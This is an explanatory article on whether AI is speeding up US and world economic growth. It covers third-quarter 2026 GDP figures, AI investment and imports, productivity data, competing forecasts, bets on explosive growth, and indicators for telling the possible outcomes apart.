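American gross domestic product (GDP), the national counterpart of GWP, grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA). This means that output rose by about 1.1% in those three months and would grow by 4.3% if it kept up that pace for a year. The pace changes a lot from one quarter to the next. The annual rate was 4% in the second quarter of 2025 and 0.2% in the fourth, according to Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). Between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, the economy grew by only about 2.2%. This is below the average since 1947, which is 3.1% according to the economist James Hamilton in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026).

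The United States produces about a quarter of world output at market exchange rates. If US growth rose by two percentage points, that would directly raise GWP growth by only about half a point, from around 3% to 3.5%.

### Building data centres and using AI

AI can raise GDP because companies spend money building it, or because people produce more by using it. The spending is easy to see. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that investment in computers rose at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter, and spending on software at 9.6%. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, estimates that AI-related investment added about 1.3 percentage points to recent growth, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points* (2026).

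But GDP counts only what a country produces itself. Statisticians add up all spending on machines, then subtract imports. If a company spends $100 million on servers and imports $90 million of them, the purchase adds $10 million to GDP. Menzie Chinn calculates in *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (Econbrowser, 2026) that AI-related investment and imports were about equal in the third quarter, so they roughly cancelled out.

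*Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reports an estimate that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 percentage points off US GDP growth. It concludes that AI investment is holding the American economy back. This misreads the estimate, because GDP calculations subtract these imports only to remove foreign machines already counted in the investment figures.

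Chinn's calculation leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, which mostly uses American workers. AI also affects spending elsewhere. Baker (2026) argues in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* that rising share prices have encouraged people to spend more, while data centres have taken builders away from other projects. Investment in other kinds of buildings has been falling since the start of 2025. The total effect of the boom could therefore be well above or below its direct contribution.

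The use of AI is harder to measure. When a law firm pays for an AI service, statisticians count the payment as one of the firm's costs, so the service adds to GDP only if the firm produces more or better legal work. The best available clue is output per hour. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) first estimated that it rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter (*Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*), then raised the estimate to 2.4% (*Productivity and Costs*, 2026).

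| Period | Growth of US output per hour, per year |
|---|---|
| Since 1947 | 2.2% |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |

Productivity growth has recovered from a weak decade and is close to its long-run average. AI may explain some of the recovery, but nearly three of the seven years since 2019 came before ChatGPT's release, and ordinary new machinery also raises output per hour. The figures are consistent with AI being a useful new technology, but they don't yet show growth outside its historical range.

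### Why a boom can look like a lasting change

Investment directly adds to growth only while it is rising. Suppose spending on data centres rises from 1% of GDP to 3% over four years, and all the equipment is made domestically. That adds about half a percentage point to growth each year. If spending then stays at 3%, it adds nothing to growth, and if it falls back to 1%, the decline reduces growth. The boom changes the growth rate permanently only if what the data centres produce keeps raising output elsewhere.

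Early estimates of growth are also unreliable. BEA initially put third-quarter growth at 3.4%. *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) put second-quarter growth at 1.5%, but BEA now puts it at 2.2%. The fast pace may not last either. *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (Chinn, 2026) cites a running estimate of 2.9% for the final quarter of the year.

The larger a lasting change in growth, the sooner we could detect it. Since the Second World War, annual US growth has typically differed from its average by around two percentage points. With that much noise, it would take about 16 years to be reasonably sure that average growth had risen from 2% to 3%. A rise to 10% would stand out within a year or two, although we still wouldn't know whether it would last.

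### What GDP misses

GDP could also understate the benefits of AI. In a conversation published by Epoch AI, Trammell points out that real GDP "is not a quantity". Statisticians measure how sales of existing products change, adjust for prices and link the yearly changes together. A new product has no price from the year before, so GDP misses most of the benefit of its arrival. It also leaves out most of the benefit of free services, such as a chatbot that helps someone plan a holiday or understand a letter from the hospital.

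A technology can also become less visible in GDP as it gets more useful. The economist Diane Coyle gives the example of artificial light (*Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’*, Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026). In the mid-19th century, people had to work three hours to pay for an hour of good reading light. By the late 20th century, it took less than half a second of work. Yet electricity generation is only about 2% of the British economy. A small AI sector would therefore be weak evidence about how much AI had changed everything else.

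None of this means that growth is accelerating without showing up in GDP. GDP also missed much of the benefit of antibiotics and electric light when they were new. For the true growth rate to be rising while the official one stays flat, the share that GDP misses would have to be increasing, and nobody has shown that it is.

### One formula, two very different answers

In 2024, Daron Acemoglu published a forecast of how much AI would raise total factor productivity over ten years, and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel published another. They used the same formula, which multiplies four numbers. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares them:

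| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy made up of tasks AI could affect | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks that are profitable to automate | 23% | 50% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of the value produced | 53.5% | 57% |
| Total gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |
| Gain per year, in percentage points | 0.07 | 0.68 |

The tenfold gap comes from differences in three assumptions, which multiply. Aghion and Bunel's first number is three times Acemoglu's, their second is about twice as large, and their third is one and a half times as large. AI has improved a great deal since 2024, so the lower numbers are now harder to defend.

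However, neither forecast provides much evidence about acceleration, because the formula can only produce a temporary boost to growth. Even if AI could profitably do every task, a 40% cost saving would raise productivity by 23% in total, or about two percentage points a year for ten years. Growth would then return to its old rate. The formula leaves out the possibility that AI workers build more AI workers or that research speeds up further research.

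### Forecasts for the next ten years

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic's research institute, starts from a similar formula and adds investment, unemployment and a small effect on research. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports how much of the economy's work AI does in each scenario, and Coyle gives the growth rates.

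| Scenario | Share of tasks that use AI in 2030 | GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | GDP growth per year by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | 1.6% higher | 2.4% |
| Substantial | 12% | 8.3% higher | 5.4% |
| Extreme | nearly a third | 32% higher | 15.4% |

Korinek and Jones's team describe these as scenarios, not predictions, and assign them no probabilities. They also surveyed 10,980 American adults about what AI would be able to do and how widely people would use it. The median answers led to roughly the substantial scenario.

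The 15.4% growth in this model comes from AI taking over office work very quickly, and it would fade once AI had taken over the work it could do. Research contributes well under 1% to labour productivity by 2030, because it still depends on physical tasks. The model leaves out rapid progress in robotics and some of the feedback between research and automation, so Korinek and colleagues say their estimate of the research effect is probably too low. The extreme scenario therefore suggests how large a temporary surge could be, but not whether growth would keep accelerating after 2030.

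Moll and Imas suggest growth of 4–5% a year as a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, though they say they aren't making a forecast. The labour economist Gad Levanon expects 3–4% a year through 2031 if there is no recession, according to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026). *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists a 2023 Goldman Sachs forecast in which AI adds 1.5 percentage points a year. If growth without AI would be a little under 2%, total growth would be almost 3.5%, which is within Levanon's range.

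People in the AI industry tend to expect much more. Amodei has suggested 10–15% a year, and the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner has suggested 30% or more. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas take this to mean growth of 100% a year, but an economy that doubled twice in ten years would need to grow by only 15% a year.

A simulation by RAND, an American research organisation, compares a world where AI only assists people with one where it can replace them completely. Growth is 3.8 percentage points a year higher on average in the second world, but the median difference is 2.6 points, because a minority of runs with very fast growth pull up the average. RAND describes the results as an upper bound because the simulation assumes that developers make advanced AI safe and deploy it successfully.

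### A tournament and some bets

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which experts and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, estimated and debated long-term risks. They also estimated the probability that world output would grow by more than 15% in at least one year before 2100. Over months of debate, the superforecasters' estimate fell from 5% to 2.5%, while the AI experts' estimate stayed at 25%. The tournament ended before the release of ChatGPT, so these numbers are a poor guide to what either group would say now.

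The institute later worked with economists at several universities and the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago on a survey about the American economy. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) questioned economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. The median forecast in every group was about 2.5% annual growth. Under a rapid scenario in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the experts' forecast rose only to around 4%.

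This is far below what the models of copied workers predict for full automation. Part of the gap arises because the survey asked about AI that does most tasks well, rather than all of them, and told respondents that regulation and other obstacles could delay adoption. The respondents also gave much weight to how slowly past technologies spread. Past adoption is a sensible guide for an ordinary technology, but no forecaster has a track record with one that can replace nearly all workers.

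Tom Cunningham has argued that disagreement about growth comes mainly from disagreement about how quickly AI will improve. But in a survey by Karger and colleagues, most of the variation in long-run forecasts came from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy. Someone can therefore expect very capable AI by 2030 and still expect growth of 4%. Coey attributes the gap between economists and AI optimists largely to economists treating weak links as a serious constraint.

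In *The Great Inflection?*, an earlier debate in Asterisk, Tamay Besiroglu and the economist Matt Clancy both assumed that AI would be deployed across the economy. Besiroglu gave explosive growth a 65% chance, and Clancy gave it 10–20%. Clancy's example of explosive growth was 20% a year, which would produce about 90 years of progress at the 20th-century pace in ten years.

Moll has bet on his view. Under *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he and Andrew Ho lose if American output per person reaches at least 15% above its previous peak in any quarter up to the end of 2033. The peak must be at least a year old, so recovering from a recession doesn't count. They have staked $240,000 against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. These stakes are fair if the chance of such growth is 20%, so presumably Moll and Ho think the chance is lower and their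 opponents think it is higher.

Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders chose a higher threshold and a later date. According to Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*, Barnett wins if either GWP or world energy consumption rises to more than 130% of its previous peak in any year before 2043. Including energy is a useful precaution because official GWP could understate a boom in machines.

The optimists would win either bet if there were a large one-time jump. We would have to keep measuring after the bets ended to learn whether growth was still accelerating.

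### Measurements that would separate the outcomes

The most direct test is whether each doubling of GWP takes less time than the last. At 10% growth, the economy doubles in about seven years, so comparing two doublings would take more than a decade. Other measurements could give an answer sooner.

| Measurement | If growth is stepping up once | If the growth rate keeps rising |
|---|---|---|
| Time for GWP to double | falls, then levels off | keeps falling |
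| Time for automated industry to make as much equipment as it already has | falls, then levels off | keeps falling |
| Yearly percentage improvement in AI software on a fixed amount of computing power | steady or falling | rising |
| Research output in fields outside AI, as computing power grows | rises at a steady percentage rate | rises at an increasing percentage rate |

These tests apply once AI does most of the work. After a temporary boost, productivity growth would instead fall back to its old rate.

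AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) suggests some earlier signs, including research output starting to depend more on computing power than on the number of researchers, and AI spreading from technology and finance into regulated, labour-intensive work such as health care. If copywriters' pay falls while nurses' and electricians' pay holds up, AI is probably replacing only the easier tasks. In May 2026, AI adoption was below 10% in most American sectors, and patents per researcher showed no clear upturn. But patents take years to appear, so they would be a late sign of faster research.

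Some popular indicators don't distinguish a one-time step from continued acceleration. For example, labour's share of American business output fell to 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since BLS records began in 1947. Machines replacing workers would reduce this share in both cases, and it could also fall for reasons unrelated to AI.

Interest rates might respond before growth does. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and companies that want to build more machines have to borrow. The interest rate on ten-year American government bonds has risen by about one percentage point over the past year. Baker reports that most observers attribute this to AI spending, but he suspects investors may expect the central bank to keep its rate higher. In simple economic models, interest rates rise by about as much as expected growth does, so investors confident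 of explosive growth within ten years would have pushed rates up by far more than one point.

The price of computers may be the most useful figure to watch now, because rapid growth from copying AI workers depends on cheap hardware. Computer prices had been falling, but they rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter, according to Baker. Demand for AI hardware is currently growing faster than factories can supply it. If prices fall again while demand keeps rising, chip production will have begun to catch up.
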